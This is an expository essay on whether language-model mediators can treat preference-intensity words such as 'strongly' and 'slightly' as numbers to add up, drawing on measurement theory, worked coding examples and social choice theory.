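# What Language-Model Mediators May Infer from Words of Preference Strength

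## The problem of adding up "strongly" and "slightly"

A mediator is a person or system that takes in several people's views and proposes one joint outcome or statement. Researchers now also give this job to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People tell these systems what they want, and how much they want it, in ordinary language. Suppose one person "strongly" prefers the earlier date for a meeting, another "slightly" prefers the later one, and the system has to recommend a single date. It can count how many people prefer each date and ignore the adverbs, or it can turn the adverbs into amounts and add them up. Adding them up seems fairer to people who care a lot, but it assumes that the adverbs express amounts.

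Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to find common ground on political questions. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Each participant writes a short opinion. One language model drafts many candidate group statements (32, for example), and a second model predicts how far each participant would agree with each draft. The system turns these predictions into a ranking for each participant, counts the rankings as in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the winner, which participants can then criticise for a further round. The system therefore estimates degrees of agreement but drops them before counting because, Tessler and colleagues write, adding up people's welfare relies on the "questionable assumption" that a mediator can weigh one person's strength of preference directly against another's.

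Strength of preference is harder to leave out in a dispute between a buyer and a seller. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) reports that AI mediators in such disputes suggested trade-offs significantly more often than human mediators did. In a trade-off, each side gives way on what matters less to it in return for what matters more, and people usually express that difference with intensity words.

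Some AI systems avoid the problem because they only facilitate group discussions. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a language model helped three-person groups pick the best of three job candidates. The model summarised the chat, prompted quiet members and argued against hasty agreement, without knowing the right answer. With the model, 56.5% of groups agreed on the best candidate, compared with 32.6% without it. The groups made the choice themselves, so the model never had to decide whose preference counted more.

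### Preferences, levels and scales

A preference compares two things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes it from words like "good", which evaluate one thing alone. Intensity words such as "strongly" and "very" are used in both comparisons and single evaluations. In "I strongly prefer A to B", "strongly" is a strength grade, which describes the gap between two options. In "I strongly agree with A" and "A is very good", "strongly" and "very" are level grades, which place one option or statement on a scale.

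How highly someone grades an option does not determine how strongly they prefer it to another. Someone who finds two restaurants excellent may only slightly prefer one of them, while someone who finds one tolerable and the other unbearable will strongly prefer the tolerable one. The stronger preference here goes with the lower level grade, so a mediator cannot treat "strongly agree" as "strongly prefer".

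A utility is a number assigned to an option, with higher numbers for options a person prefers. Economists once used the word to mean an amount of pleasure. In the early twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody had an accurate way to measure such amounts, so social scientists should consider only the order of people's preferences.

Whether numbers convey more than order depends on the kind of scale they belong to. Most people still use the classification that the psychologist S. S. Stevens proposed in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). He was responding to a British committee whose 19 members had debated for seven years whether human sensation can be measured, and ended as divided as they began. Stevens replied that measurement comes in several forms, which he sorted by how their numbers can be changed without losing information.

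An ordinal scale records only order. The winner of a race may have finished just ahead of the runner-up or a full lap ahead, and their places are "first" and "second" either way. An interval scale also records the relative size of gaps, but its zero and unit are arbitrary. In Celsius, the step from 41 to 43 degrees equals the step from 27 to 29. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out, 60 degrees is not twice as hot as 30, because the Celsius zero does not mark an absence of temperature. The same entry notes that when people rate their agreement from 1 to 7, there is no obvious reason to think that the step from 5 to 6 equals the step from 6 to 7. A ratio scale has a true zero, so "twice as much" is meaningful. A 12-metre rope is twice as long as a 6-metre one, whether they are measured in metres or feet.

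Differences on an interval scale can be compared as ratios. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is twice a rise from 10 to 15, and it is still twice as large in Fahrenheit (18 degrees against 9). If one person's utilities formed an interval scale, "I prefer A to B twice as much as I prefer C to D" would make sense for that person. But finding out how much someone prefers A to B takes both a procedure for measuring intensity and a scale for the results, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and an adverb in a chat message provides neither.

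### One strong preference against two moderate ones

Suppose that one person strongly prefers option A to option B, and two people moderately prefer B to A. To add up these preferences, a mediator needs a coding, a rule that assigns a number to each word. The obvious coding is 1 for "slightly", 2 for "moderately" and 3 for "strongly". A then gets 3 points, B gets 2 + 2 = 4, and B wins. Another mediator might give "strongly" more weight and code the words as 1, 2 and 5, in which case A wins by 5 to 4. Both codings keep the words in the same order, but they produce different winners from the same three statements.

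| Method | Support for A | Support for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, words coded 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 4 | B |
| Sum, words coded 1, 2, 5 | 5 | 4 | A |
| Sum, words coded 1, 4, 9 | 9 | 8 | A |
| Majority vote | 1 | 2 | B |

The coding 1, 4, 9 is the obvious coding squared. More generally, let *m* be the code for "moderately" and *s* the code for "strongly". The sum favours A whenever *s* > 2*m* and B whenever *s* < 2*m*. The recommendation therefore depends on whether a strong preference is more than twice the size of a moderate one, which the order of the words does not determine.

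Some rules don't depend on the coding. Majority vote uses only the direction of each preference, so it always picks B. A rule that avoids the largest single loss always picks A, as long as one person's "strongly" outranks another's "moderately", because B would go against someone's strong preference and A would go against only moderate ones. However, majority vote would pick B even if the two people who preferred it barely cared and the third cared enormously. The loss rule would pick A even if a hundred people moderately preferred B. Adding up is appealing because it falls between these extremes, but it requires knowing how much stronger one word is than another.

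Even when participants supply the numbers themselves, someone still has to choose a rule for combining them. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) presents cases in which two users rate five options from 0 to 10, and the option with the highest total is not the one whose lower rating is highest. In one case, an option rated 1 and 9 has the highest total, while an option rated 4 and 4 has the highest minimum.

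### What "strongly" invites a mediator to infer

The most modest inference is about the order of strengths within one person. If someone strongly prefers A to B and slightly prefers C to D, it is natural to conclude that the gap between A and B is larger for that person. Much mediation needs only this inference, and the mediator doesn't have to judge whether one person cares more than the other. Suppose a buyer strongly wants a full refund and slightly wants to keep a bad review online, while the seller slightly wants to keep part of the money and strongly wants the review removed. A full refund in exchange for removing the review suits both of them better than a partial refund with the review left up, at least if neither one's feelings about the money depend on the review.

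Inferring the size of a gap takes more than the order of the words. Coding slight, moderate and strong preferences as 1, 2 and 3 implies that a strong preference is one and a half times a moderate one, while coding them as 1, 2 and 5 makes it two and a half times. A mediator that treats either set of numbers as amounts commits scale promotion, which means it handles data as if they came from a stronger scale than anyone has established. Measurement theory has exact tests for whether a claim about such sizes is meaningful, and the order of three adverbs alone is not enough to meet them.

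Adding up preferences also requires comparing them between people. Suppose that all three people do have preferences in the proportions 1, 2 and 3, so that the obvious coding is right for each of them taken alone. The person who favours A might still feel everything 1.5 times as strongly as the other two. That person's 3 would then be 4.5 on the others' scale, which beats 4, so A would win after all. People may also use the words differently, with a blunt person saying "strongly" where a reserved one says "slightly". Researchers can learn a lot about word use from experiments, but it is much harder to test whether one person's units of utility equal another's. Social choice theorists usually make this an explicit assumption, called interpersonal comparability.

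### What it would mean for a model to "convert" a word

The claim that a language model "converts" a word like "strongly" into a number can mean several things, and each requires different evidence.

The model may write a number when a task requires one. A user can ask it to place "moderately" on a scale from 0 to 10. An action can also require a number, as in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (Tabach, 2026), where a model has to fill in a figure to increase something "slightly" or "substantially". Anyone can inspect these numbers, but a model that writes 2 for "moderately" when asked may not use that 2 when it mediates.

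Or the model may act as if it had weighed a number. If it recommends A in the example above, its choice fits both a sum in which "strongly" counts more than twice as much as "moderately" and the rule that avoids the largest single loss. If it recommends B, its choice fits both the coding 1, 2, 3 and plain majority vote. Because one recommendation can fit several rules, an auditor needs many cases in which the candidate rules disagree. Even a close fit across many cases is evidence only about behaviour. Du labels each choice by the rule whose winner it matches, but cautions that such a label does not imply that the model "internally represented or followed" the rule.

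Finally, the model may hold a graded quantity internally, meaning a pattern of activity in its network that rises with the strength of preference in the text and affects the recommendation. To show this, researchers would have to find the pattern, alter it, and check that the recommendation shifts accordingly. A model could have such a pattern and still write poor numbers on request, or write orderly numbers such as 1, 2, 3 without having one. Even a clear internal quantity would only describe how the model processes the word "strongly". The person who typed it might have a much weaker preference than the quantity indicates, or a stronger one.

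### A measurement or an agreed score

Suppose a mediator codes "strongly" as 3 and "moderately" as 2, and someone on the losing side asks why. The mediator could answer that the numbers are measurements, and that a strong preference really is one and a half times as strong as a moderate one. Or it could answer that the numbers are scores under a rule the participants accepted. Either answer could make the arithmetic legitimate, but they need quite different support.

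In *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, the statistician David Hand (1996) distinguishes representational from operational measurement. In representational measurement, numbers mirror relations among the things measured, as when longer rods get larger numbers. In operational measurement, the procedure defines the quantity, and nobody has to assume a reality behind it. An interview with Hand (2017), in *Measuring sticks*, uses the name "pragmatic" for much the same idea, with inflation and well-being as examples. Statisticians define both partly by deciding how to measure them.

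The line between the two is not perfectly sharp. Stevens thought that numerals "represent facts and conventions", and even temperature is partly conventional. The physicist Ernst Mach noted in 1896 that different thermometer fluids expand unevenly relative to one another, and concluded that equal steps of temperature have no definite meaning until people choose a standard fluid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, realists about measurement reply that scientists could hardly talk of accuracy and error if there were no true value. Anyone who presents a mediator's numbers as measurements takes on the realist's burden of explaining what would make a 3 wrong.

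A score does not have to measure an underlying quantity. English football awarded two points for a win until 1981 and has awarded three since, but the change did not mean that winning had become 50% more valuable. Clubs accept the league table because they know the points before the season starts. Smith (2013) similarly argues, in *"Measurement theory" and its mis-application to attack Range Voting*, that critics misuse measurement theory when they use it to object to numbers in range voting, a method in which voters give each candidate a score. But a numerical ballot is an easier case than a chat message, because the voter chooses the number. When someone writes "strongly" to a mediator, the mediator converts the word into a number, often without mentioning it.

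Hand defends operational measurement by arguing that people who share a convention can usefully discuss things in its terms. This defence applies to a mediator only if the participants share the convention. Hand also warns against reification, which is mistaking a useful construct for something real, and a mediator's totals make this mistake easy. "The group prefers A by 5 to 4" sounds like a finding about the group, even though a different coding would have reversed the result.

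People can accept a coding only if they know it, but once they know that "strongly" counts for five points and "moderately" for two, they have a reason to say "strongly". Tessler and colleagues raise this worry about mediators that add up welfare. If the two supporters of B in the example switch to "strongly", B wins by 10 to 5. Once everybody says "strongly", the sum gives the same result as a majority vote.

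## What measurement theory allows for one person's words

A mediator that presents its numbers as measurements has to justify them for each person separately before adding them up across people. Representational measurement theory is the standard account of what that justification requires. Diez (1997), in *A Hundred Years of Numbers*, describes the theory as a merger of two complementary lines of work by the philosopher Patrick Suppes. Hermann von Helmholtz, Otto Hölder and Norman Campbell had studied what objects must be like to be measurable, and Stevens had classified the resulting scales.

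### Representation and uniqueness

People can lay two rods side by side to see which is longer, or put them end to end, without using numbers. Lengths in metres reflect both operations, because the longer rod gets the larger number and two rods end to end get the sum of their numbers. A representation theorem gives the conditions that objects must meet for such numbers to exist. A uniqueness theorem gives the other sets of numbers that would do equally well. For rods, these are the original numbers multiplied by any positive constant, which is why feet serve as well as metres. Squared lengths would keep the rods in order, but the number for two rods end to end would no longer be the sum of their separate numbers.

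Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, treat these as the two fundamental problems of measurement. Solving them requires deciding beforehand which numerical relation should represent which observation. *Measurement Problems of Theory and Application* notes that anyone can match a finite set of objects to numbers if any relation among the numbers is allowed. Even with weight, one can represent putting two objects on the same pan by multiplying their numbers instead of adding them, and the admissible transformation is then raising every number to the same power. Numbers therefore have no scale type of their own, and nobody can tell from 1, 2 and 3 alone whether they are ranks or amounts.

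| Scale | What the numbers record | Admissible transformations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Any one-to-one relabelling | Football shirt numbers |
| Ordinal | Order | Any increasing function | Hardness of minerals |
| Ordered metric | Order, and the order of the gaps | Any increasing function that also keeps the gaps in order | Ranked differences in liking |
| Interval | Relative size of gaps | *x* → α*x* + β, with α > 0 | Celsius temperature |
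| Ratio | Relative size of amounts | *x* → α*x*, with α > 0 | Mass |
| Absolute | A count | None | Number of people in a room |

Stevens's original classification did not include the ordered metric scale, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950. Suppes and Zinnes describe a closely related scale that they call hyperordinal. Their example replaces the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 with 1, 2, 5 and 15. The replacement is admissible because every gap that was larger than another is still larger. But the ratio of the last gap to the one before it rises from 2 to more than 3.

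### Testing statements for meaningfulness

Suppes and Zinnes count a numerical statement as meaningful if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible transformation. A meaningful statement can therefore be false. Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022) point out in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* that "A Chihuahua is three times as tall as a Great Dane" is meaningful because it is false whether height is measured in metres or feet.

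These three search-engine researchers illustrate the test with five temperature readings from Paris (2, 2, 4, 8 and 36 °C) and five from Rome (1, 2, 4, 15 and 34 °C). The two cities have the same median, whether the readings are in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Paris has the lower mean on both scales (10.4 against 11.2 °C, or 50.7 against 52.2 °F). But the geometric mean (the fifth root of the product of the five readings) is higher for Paris in Celsius and higher for Rome in Fahrenheit. A claim about which city has the higher geometric mean is therefore not meaningful.

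The ordinary mean also fails with ordinal numbers. Suppose someone comparing two holidays has two slight preferences and one strong one about the food, and three moderate preferences about the hotels. The median preference is weaker for food under any coding that keeps the words in order. The mean is also weaker for food if slight, moderate and strong are coded 1, 2 and 3 (1.67 against 2), but it is stronger if they are coded 1, 2 and 5 (2.33 against 2). A mediator could not conclude from these words that the person cares more about the hotel on average.

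| Statement about one person's utilities | Ordinal | Ordered metric | Interval | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The median of these five options is higher than the median of those five | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The gap between *a* and *b* is larger than the gap between *b* and *c* | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The mean of these options is higher than the mean of those | No | In special cases | Yes | Yes |
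| The gap between *a* and *b* is twice the gap between *b* and *c* | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Option *a* has twice the utility of *b* | No | No | No | Yes |

If *a* is higher than *b* and *b* is higher than *c*, the average of *a* and *c* is higher than *b* exactly when the gap between *a* and *b* is larger than the gap between *b* and *c*. An ordered metric scale records which gap is larger, so it can settle this special case. Suppes and Zinnes caution that whether a scale permits addition depends on the whole statement. On an interval scale, one can compare two means but cannot claim that two values together exceed a third, because the truth of that claim can change when the same number is subtracted from every value. For example, 1 + 2 > 2 is true, but subtracting 1 from each value gives 0 + 1 > 1, which is false.

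### From comparing gaps to an interval scale

A person may be able to compare the strength of two preferences, even though nobody can lay them end to end: "I prefer *a* to *b* more than I prefer *c* to *d*." Let *ab* ≽ *cd* mean that the person prefers *a* to *b* at least as much as *c* to *d*, and let *ab* ~ *cd* mean that the two preferences are equally strong. The standard treatment of such comparisons is *Foundations of Measurement* (1971), by David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky. If the comparisons meet the following conditions, the options form a difference structure.

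| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The person can compare any two gaps, and the comparisons are transitive | *ab* ≽ *cd* or *cd* ≽ *ab*; if *ab* ≽ *cd* and *cd* ≽ *ef*, then *ab* ≽ *ef* |
| Reversal | If going from *b* to *a* is at least as large a gain as going from *d* to *c*, then going back is at least as large a loss | If *ab* ≽ *cd*, then *dc* ≽ *ba* |
| Combination | Two adjacent gaps that are each at least as large as their counterparts add up to a total that is at least as large | If *ab* ≽ *a′b′* and *bc* ≽ *b′c′*, then *ac* ≽ *a′c′* |
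| Solvability | Inside any larger gap, some option marks off a smaller gap exactly, starting from either end | If *ab* ≽ *cd* ≽ *aa*, then some *d′* and *d″* exist with *ad′* ~ *cd* ~ *d″b* |
| Archimedean | Enough copies of a small gap will exceed any larger one | If equal, non-zero steps *a*₂*a*₁ ~ *a*₃*a*₂ ~ … all fit inside one gap, the sequence is finite |

These conditions let an observer build a ruler for strength of preference. Suppose a buyer could receive any refund between nothing and $100, and let the improvement from $0 to $5 be the unit. Solvability guarantees that some larger refund improves on $5 by exactly as much. If extra dollars matter less and less to this buyer, that refund might be $11, and the next mark might be $18. The steps between marks are equal in preference, though not in dollars. The combination condition makes any two stretches with the same number of steps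 equal, so counting steps gives consistent results. The Archimedean condition ensures that the count always ends. A gap of twelve steps is three times as large as a gap of four, and smaller units can measure any remainder.

The observer has made only two free choices, which are where to start counting and which gap to use as the unit. Another observer could choose differently, but the two sets of utilities would be related by *u′* = α*u* + β, with α > 0. The constants cancel in any ratio of gaps:

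[*u′*(*a*) − *u′*(*b*)] / [*u′*(*c*) − *u′*(*d*)] = [*u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*)] / [*u*(*c*) − *u*(*d*)]

The result is an interval scale, and "twice as strong a preference" is meaningful for this buyer.

### Which conditions a few remarks can meet

A mediator usually has a short list of options and a few remarks about them. The remarks sort the gaps in preference between options into grades, but they don't show how any two "strong" gaps compare, so the order is incomplete. They also don't test transitivity, because the words have a fixed order and gaps sorted by word can never form a cycle, even if the person's direct comparisons of the same gaps would. They usually don't test reversal either, since someone who strongly prefers a refund to a repair rarely adds how bad it would be to lose the refund and get the repair.

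It takes several remarks to contradict the combination condition. Suppose someone strongly prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, and only slightly prefers *a′* to *b′* and *b′* to *c′*. If they also moderately prefer *a* to *c* but strongly prefer *a′* to *c′*, no set of utilities fits all six remarks.

The Archimedean condition holds trivially for a short list, because no sequence of options can go on forever. Short lists usually fail solvability. If the only options are a refund, a repair and store credit, there may be no option exactly as far below the refund as store credit is below the repair. Suppes and Zinnes use a similar condition, that every two options have a midpoint, which requires infinitely many options. Their version for finite lists requires neighbouring options to be equally spaced. Sums of money can satisfy solvability, but the person still has to judge when two gaps are equal,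 and adverbs don't express exact equality. Some methods collect such judgments directly, but they require many more questions.

Without solvability, it is harder to state when a ranking of gaps fits any utilities. Dana Scott and Suppes proved in 1958 that no simple, finite list of axioms covers every finite case. For a particular short list of options, though, a computer can check whether the ranking fits by testing whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution. The same inequalities also show how far the person's words narrow down the utilities.

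### One strong preference and one slight one

Suppose a buyer strongly prefers a full refund (*a*) to a repair (*b*), and slightly prefers the repair to store credit (*c*). Assume that the buyer uses the words consistently, so that "strongly" always marks a larger gap than "slightly". The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so let *u*(*a*) = 1 and *u*(*c*) = 0. Then

1 − *u*(*b*) > *u*(*b*) − 0, which gives *u*(*b*) < 0.5.

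The buyer prefers the repair to the credit, so *u*(*b*) is also above 0. A ranking alone would allow any value between 0 and 1, and the two adverbs rule out the upper half. An interval scale would leave one value, but several fit what the buyer said. The coding 1, 2, 3 puts *u*(*b*) at 0.25, because the repair is then one unit above the credit and three below the refund. The coding 1, 2, 5 puts it at about 0.17. If "strongly" counted for only 1.2 times as much as "slightly", it would be about 0.45.

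The bound is enough for some decisions. Suppose the buyer has several identical faulty lamps, and the utilities for separate lamps add up. With two lamps, one refund and one store credit are worth 1, while two repairs are worth 2*u*(*b*), which is less than 1, so the mediator can recommend the refund and the credit. With three lamps, one refund and two credits are still worth 1, but three repairs could be worth anything up to 1.5. The repairs are better if *u*(*b*) is above one third and worse if it is below, and the buyer's words are consistent with both. In general, the bound is enough to determine the better option whenever at least half the lamps would earn a refund. A mediator that used the coding 1, 2, 3 would value three repairs at 0.75 and recommend one refund and two credits, even though the buyer's words don't determine which option is better.

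Gerasimou (2020), in *Efficient Allocation with Ordinal Preference Intensities*, notes that choices between gambles reflect attitudes to risk as well as strength of preference. A cautious buyer might therefore choose a certain repair over an even chance of a refund or store credit, even if the same arithmetic favors the gamble.

More remarks narrow the range but don't determine an exact value. Suppose the buyer also moderately prefers the repair to a discount voucher, and slightly prefers the voucher to nothing. Set the refund at 1 and nothing at 0. If the strong gap is larger than the moderate one, and the moderate larger than the slight, then the repair is below two thirds, and the voucher is below one third and less than half the value of the repair. Using the same word twice is less informative. If the buyer strongly prefers *a* to *b* and strongly prefers *b* to *c*, either gap could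 be larger, and *u*(*b*) could again be anywhere between 0 and 1.

Three remarks about three options can also show that a coding is faulty. Someone may slightly prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, and *a* to *c*. These remarks are consistent, since "slightly" covers a range of gaps. But if every slight preference is coded as exactly 1, the gap between *a* and *c* has to be both 1 and 2, the sum of the other two gaps.

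### Ranking gaps without adding them

The worked bound assumes that one person's gaps add up, so the gap between *a* and *c* equals the gap between *a* and *b* plus the gap between *b* and *c*. In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson saw no reason why people's comparisons should obey the combination condition that such sums require. *Simple Preference Intensity Comparisons* (Gerasimou, 2019) offers a model without this condition.

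This model assigns a number *s*(*a*,*b*) to each pair of options, but none to single options. A larger number means a stronger preference, and swapping the options changes the sign, so *s*(*b*,*a*) = −*s*(*a*,*b*). If someone prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, then *s*(*a*,*c*) must be at least as large as both *s*(*a*,*b*) and *s*(*b*,*c*), but it need not equal their sum. Gerasimou proves that such numbers exist for a finite set of options exactly when a person's comparisons satisfy order, reversal and a mild consistency condition: anyone who prefers *a* to *c* at least as much as *b* to *c* must like *a* at least as much as *b*. The numbers are purely ordinal, so any increasing transformation that keeps the sign convention works equally well.

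A person might rank the six gaps among four options, from largest to smallest, as *ad*, *bd*, *ac*, *ab*, *bc*, *cd*. No utilities fit this ranking, though it looks reasonable. Since *ab* is larger than *cd*, adding *bc* to both would make *ac* larger than *bd*, but the person ranked *bd* above *ac*. Gerasimou's model allows this ranking.

Such cases become common as the number of options grows. With three options and no ties, Gerasimou's model allows 12 possible rankings, and utilities fit all of them, so the bound on *u*(*b*) holds. With four options, utilities fit 240 of 384 rankings. With five, they fit 13,680 of 92,160, or about 15%. These figures count logical possibilities, though, and people's actual rankings might mostly be ones that utilities fit.

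The looser model supports fewer recommendations. Choosing between two repairs and a refund plus a store credit means weighing one larger gain against one smaller loss, so a ranking of gaps is enough if the lamps don't affect each other. With three lamps, one gain has to outweigh two losses, and a ranking of gaps gives no way to add the losses. In the 2020 paper (latest version July 2026), Gerasimou numbers the gaps by rank and warns that a gap numbered 6 is not twice a gap numbered 3. The same warning applies to the coding 1, 2, 3, which is also a list of ranks. Gerasimou quotes the psychologist Ivo Vlaev and colleagues (2011), who liken perception to a pan balance that tips towards the heavier side but doesn't measure either weight.

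### Whether the theory asks too much

Critics have long complained that few useful measurements in psychology would pass these tests. An operationalist can defend any coding of "slightly" and "strongly" with Stevens's broad definition of measurement, which requires only a consistent rule. But Stevens warned that means of ordinal data are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal. He tolerated such means because they often led to "fruitful results", and this concession matters in the later dispute over averaging survey answers.

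Suppes and Zinnes discuss the same problem using a kitchen scale. Its pointer gives the weight of a steak because someone has checked the readings against a proper measurement of mass. Many mental tests and questionnaires also give readings, but nobody has checked them against a comparable measurement. Suppes and Zinnes hesitate to call these instruments useless because so many people use them. A coding of intensity words might be useful in the same way. If buyers who score 3 regularly refuse a compromise that buyers who score 1 accept, that would justify using the score to predict refusals, but it would not show that the first group's preferences are three times as strong.

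The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, argue that people who use Stevens's categories to choose statistical methods ignore both the classical criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. Robinson (1965) had blamed much of the earlier criticism on Stevens's unclear wording, and restated the invariance test in set theory to prove general versions of his results. The test shows which conclusions depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers, but it does not forbid any calculation.

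Representational measurement theory relaxed the requirements for measurement. According to the handbook chapter *Representational Measurement Theory*, earlier critics noticed that psychological phenomena did not fit the models of measurement used in physics, and wrongly concluded that sound psychological measurement was impossible. Representational theorists responded by adapting those models. One result was difference structures, which lead to an interval scale without requiring any operation like laying rods end to end.

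The psychologist Joel Michell rejects representationalism, the view that people assign numbers to objects in order to mirror them, for a different reason. On his realist view, measurement discovers ratios that already exist between magnitudes. This makes it no easier for a mediator to justify a coding, because Michell treats whether an attribute is quantitative as an empirical question and criticises psychologists for assuming the answer. Strength of preference would have to prove quantitative before "three times as strong" could be true or false.

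### Good reasons for a number

A dispute among search-engine researchers shows how a sensible reason for choosing numbers can seem to establish a scale. One common score, reciprocal rank, gives a page of search results 1 if the first relevant result is in first place, 1/2 if it is in second, 1/3 if it is in third, and so on. Moving that result from first place to second therefore lowers the score as much as going from a relevant result in second place to none. Ferrante and colleagues argued that such scores do not form an interval scale and proposed replacing them with evenly spaced ranks.

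Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, replied that a score is sound if there is an external reason for each number. His main example is a university that pays its four ranks of professor $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week. The ranks are only ordered categories, but the provost can average the salaries without worrying about scale types. The provost can also meaningfully say that the last promotion brings a raise 1.5 times as large as the one before it. In Moffat's view, reciprocal rank would be equally sound if market research found that users valued the results in proportion to their scores.

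Ferrante and colleagues answered that having a rationale for the numbers "does not imply or guarantee any scale properties". Those properties depend on conditions such as solvability, which someone has to establish for the things being measured. Ferrante and colleagues also claimed that an interval scale must have equal steps, so nobody can average the professors' salaries. That claim is too strong, because Suppes and Zinnes describe how evenly spaced tones can serve as a standard for locating other tones anywhere between them. Similarly, a ruler needs evenly spaced marks, but it can measure objects whose lengths differ by unequal amounts. *An Intrinsic Framework of Information Retrieval Evaluation Measures* (2023) nevertheless builds a classification of search scores on the equal-spacing view.

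The salary example works because dollars already exist as a measured quantity, and the university's table only lists how many go with each rank. Moffat notes that a $50 rise for a junior professor might bring as much utility as a $100 rise for a more senior one, and that anyone interested in utility would need a different table. A mediator that codes "strongly" as 3 needs a different table too. There may be good reasons to choose 3, such as simplicity or even-looking steps, but none is evidence about the size of the preference. The evenly spaced ranks that Ferrante and colleagues propose would not help, because for three intensity words they are also 1, 2 and 3.

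Moffat also cites a parable by Frederic Lord (1953), in which a statistician averages the numbers on football shirts and explains that numbers "don't remember where they came from". Ferrante and colleagues point to a later analysis by Annemarie Zand Scholten and Denny Borsboom, which found that the averages in the story showed whether someone had tampered with the machine that handed out the numbers, but revealed nothing about the players. Similarly, averages of coded words can show that a person has started to speak more emphatically, whether or not their preferences have become stronger.

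Another of Moffat's examples is closer to what a mediator does. Conference chairs code referees' verdicts from −3 for "strong reject" to +3 for "strong accept" and leave out 0, so the step from "weak reject" to "weak accept" is twice as large as the others. Moffat considers the average score defensible if the chairs fix the coding before they see the results and can argue for it. He accepts that a different coding might admit different papers. The average is then an agreed score, like the points in a football league, rather than a measurement of how much more the referees liked the accepted papers.

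## What social choice theory allows across several people

Suppose a mediator met every demand of measurement theory and obtained an interval scale of preference for each participant. It would still have to combine those scales into one recommendation. Social choice theory studies how groups can do this, and its most famous result is negative. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proposed four conditions for turning individual rankings into a group ranking:

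- The method works for any rankings people might have, and the group ranking never goes in a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking puts that option higher (the Pareto condition).
- The group ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two (independence).
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no method meets all four conditions when there are three or more options. Majority voting fails because it can produce a cycle. Roberts (2006) repeats the classic example in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*. One person ranks the options *x*, *y*, *z*, another ranks them *y*, *z*, *x*, and a third ranks them *z*, *x*, *y*. Majorities then prefer *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*.

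Arrow's methods use only rankings. In the Nobel lecture *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Amartya Sen (1999) traces this restriction to a 1940s consensus that comparing utilities between people "has no meaning". Sen's 1970 framework also lets methods use utilities, and makes explicit which comparisons between people each method relies on.

### Five kinds of information about utility

D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, define each kind of information by the changes to people's utilities that leave it intact. A method must rank the options the same way before and after any of these changes. This is the meaningfulness test from measurement theory, applied to several people at once. In the table, *u*ᵢ stands for person *i*'s utilities, and "cardinal" is the economists' word for utilities on an interval scale. The constant α moves the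 zero, and the positive constant β changes the unit.

| Information | Permitted change to *u*ᵢ | What a mediator can compare | Rules it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, no comparison between people | φᵢ(*u*ᵢ): a separate increasing function for each person | One person's options | Majority vote between two options |
| Ordinal, comparable levels | φ(*u*ᵢ): the same increasing function for everyone | Also how well off different people are | Best worst-off result, median grade |
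| Cardinal, no comparison between people | αᵢ + βᵢ*u*ᵢ | One person's options and gaps | Nothing new, given independence |
| Cardinal, comparable units | αᵢ + β*u*ᵢ | Also different people's gaps | Largest sum |
| Cardinal, full comparability | α + β*u*ᵢ | Different people's levels and gaps | All of the above, and some blends |

When only utility levels can be compared across people, a mediator can tell that one person would be better off under A than another would be, but not by how much. Suppose a method using only this information also treats everyone alike, respects unanimous preferences and doesn't change its ranking abruptly when utilities change slightly. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, report that such a method must judge every option by one fixed position in the group, such as the worst-off person, the best-off person or the median.

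Even full comparability permits fewer rules than it seems to. Roberts considers a rule that treats utilities of 10 and 10 for two people as exactly as good as 8 and 14, as a rule that gives the worse-off person double weight would. Because the utility scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, the same rule must also treat 10 and 10 as exactly as good as 9 and 12, and as 6 and 18. It therefore cannot permit small inequalities while penalizing larger ones at an increasing rate.

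### Why a sum needs a common unit but no common zero

Suppose each person's utilities have their own zero but share a unit, so that *u*ᵢ′ = αᵢ + β*u*ᵢ. The difference between the totals for A and B is then

Σ*u*ᵢ′(A) − Σ*u*ᵢ′(B) = Σ[αᵢ + β*u*ᵢ(A)] − Σ[αᵢ + β*u*ᵢ(B)] = β Σ[*u*ᵢ(A) − *u*ᵢ(B)].

Each αᵢ appears once in A's total and once in B's, so it cancels out of the difference between them. The common β is positive, so it can change the size of the difference but not its sign. If someone adds 100 to all their own ratings, both totals rise by 100 and the winner stays the same.

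If each person has a separate unit, the difference becomes Σβᵢ[*u*ᵢ(A) − *u*ᵢ(B)], and the units act as weights. In the example, one person strongly prefers A, with a gap of 3, and two moderately prefer B, with gaps of 2 each, so the difference is 3β₁ − 2β₂ − 2β₃. Its sign depends on the units, which is why A won when the first person felt everything 1.5 times as strongly as the others.

A common zero matters if different numbers of people rate the options. If five people rate A and three rate B, adding 100 to every rating raises A's total by 500 and B's by 300. A mediator that totals whatever ratings it finds in a conversation can therefore rank the options wrongly, because the ranking can depend on where zero is set.

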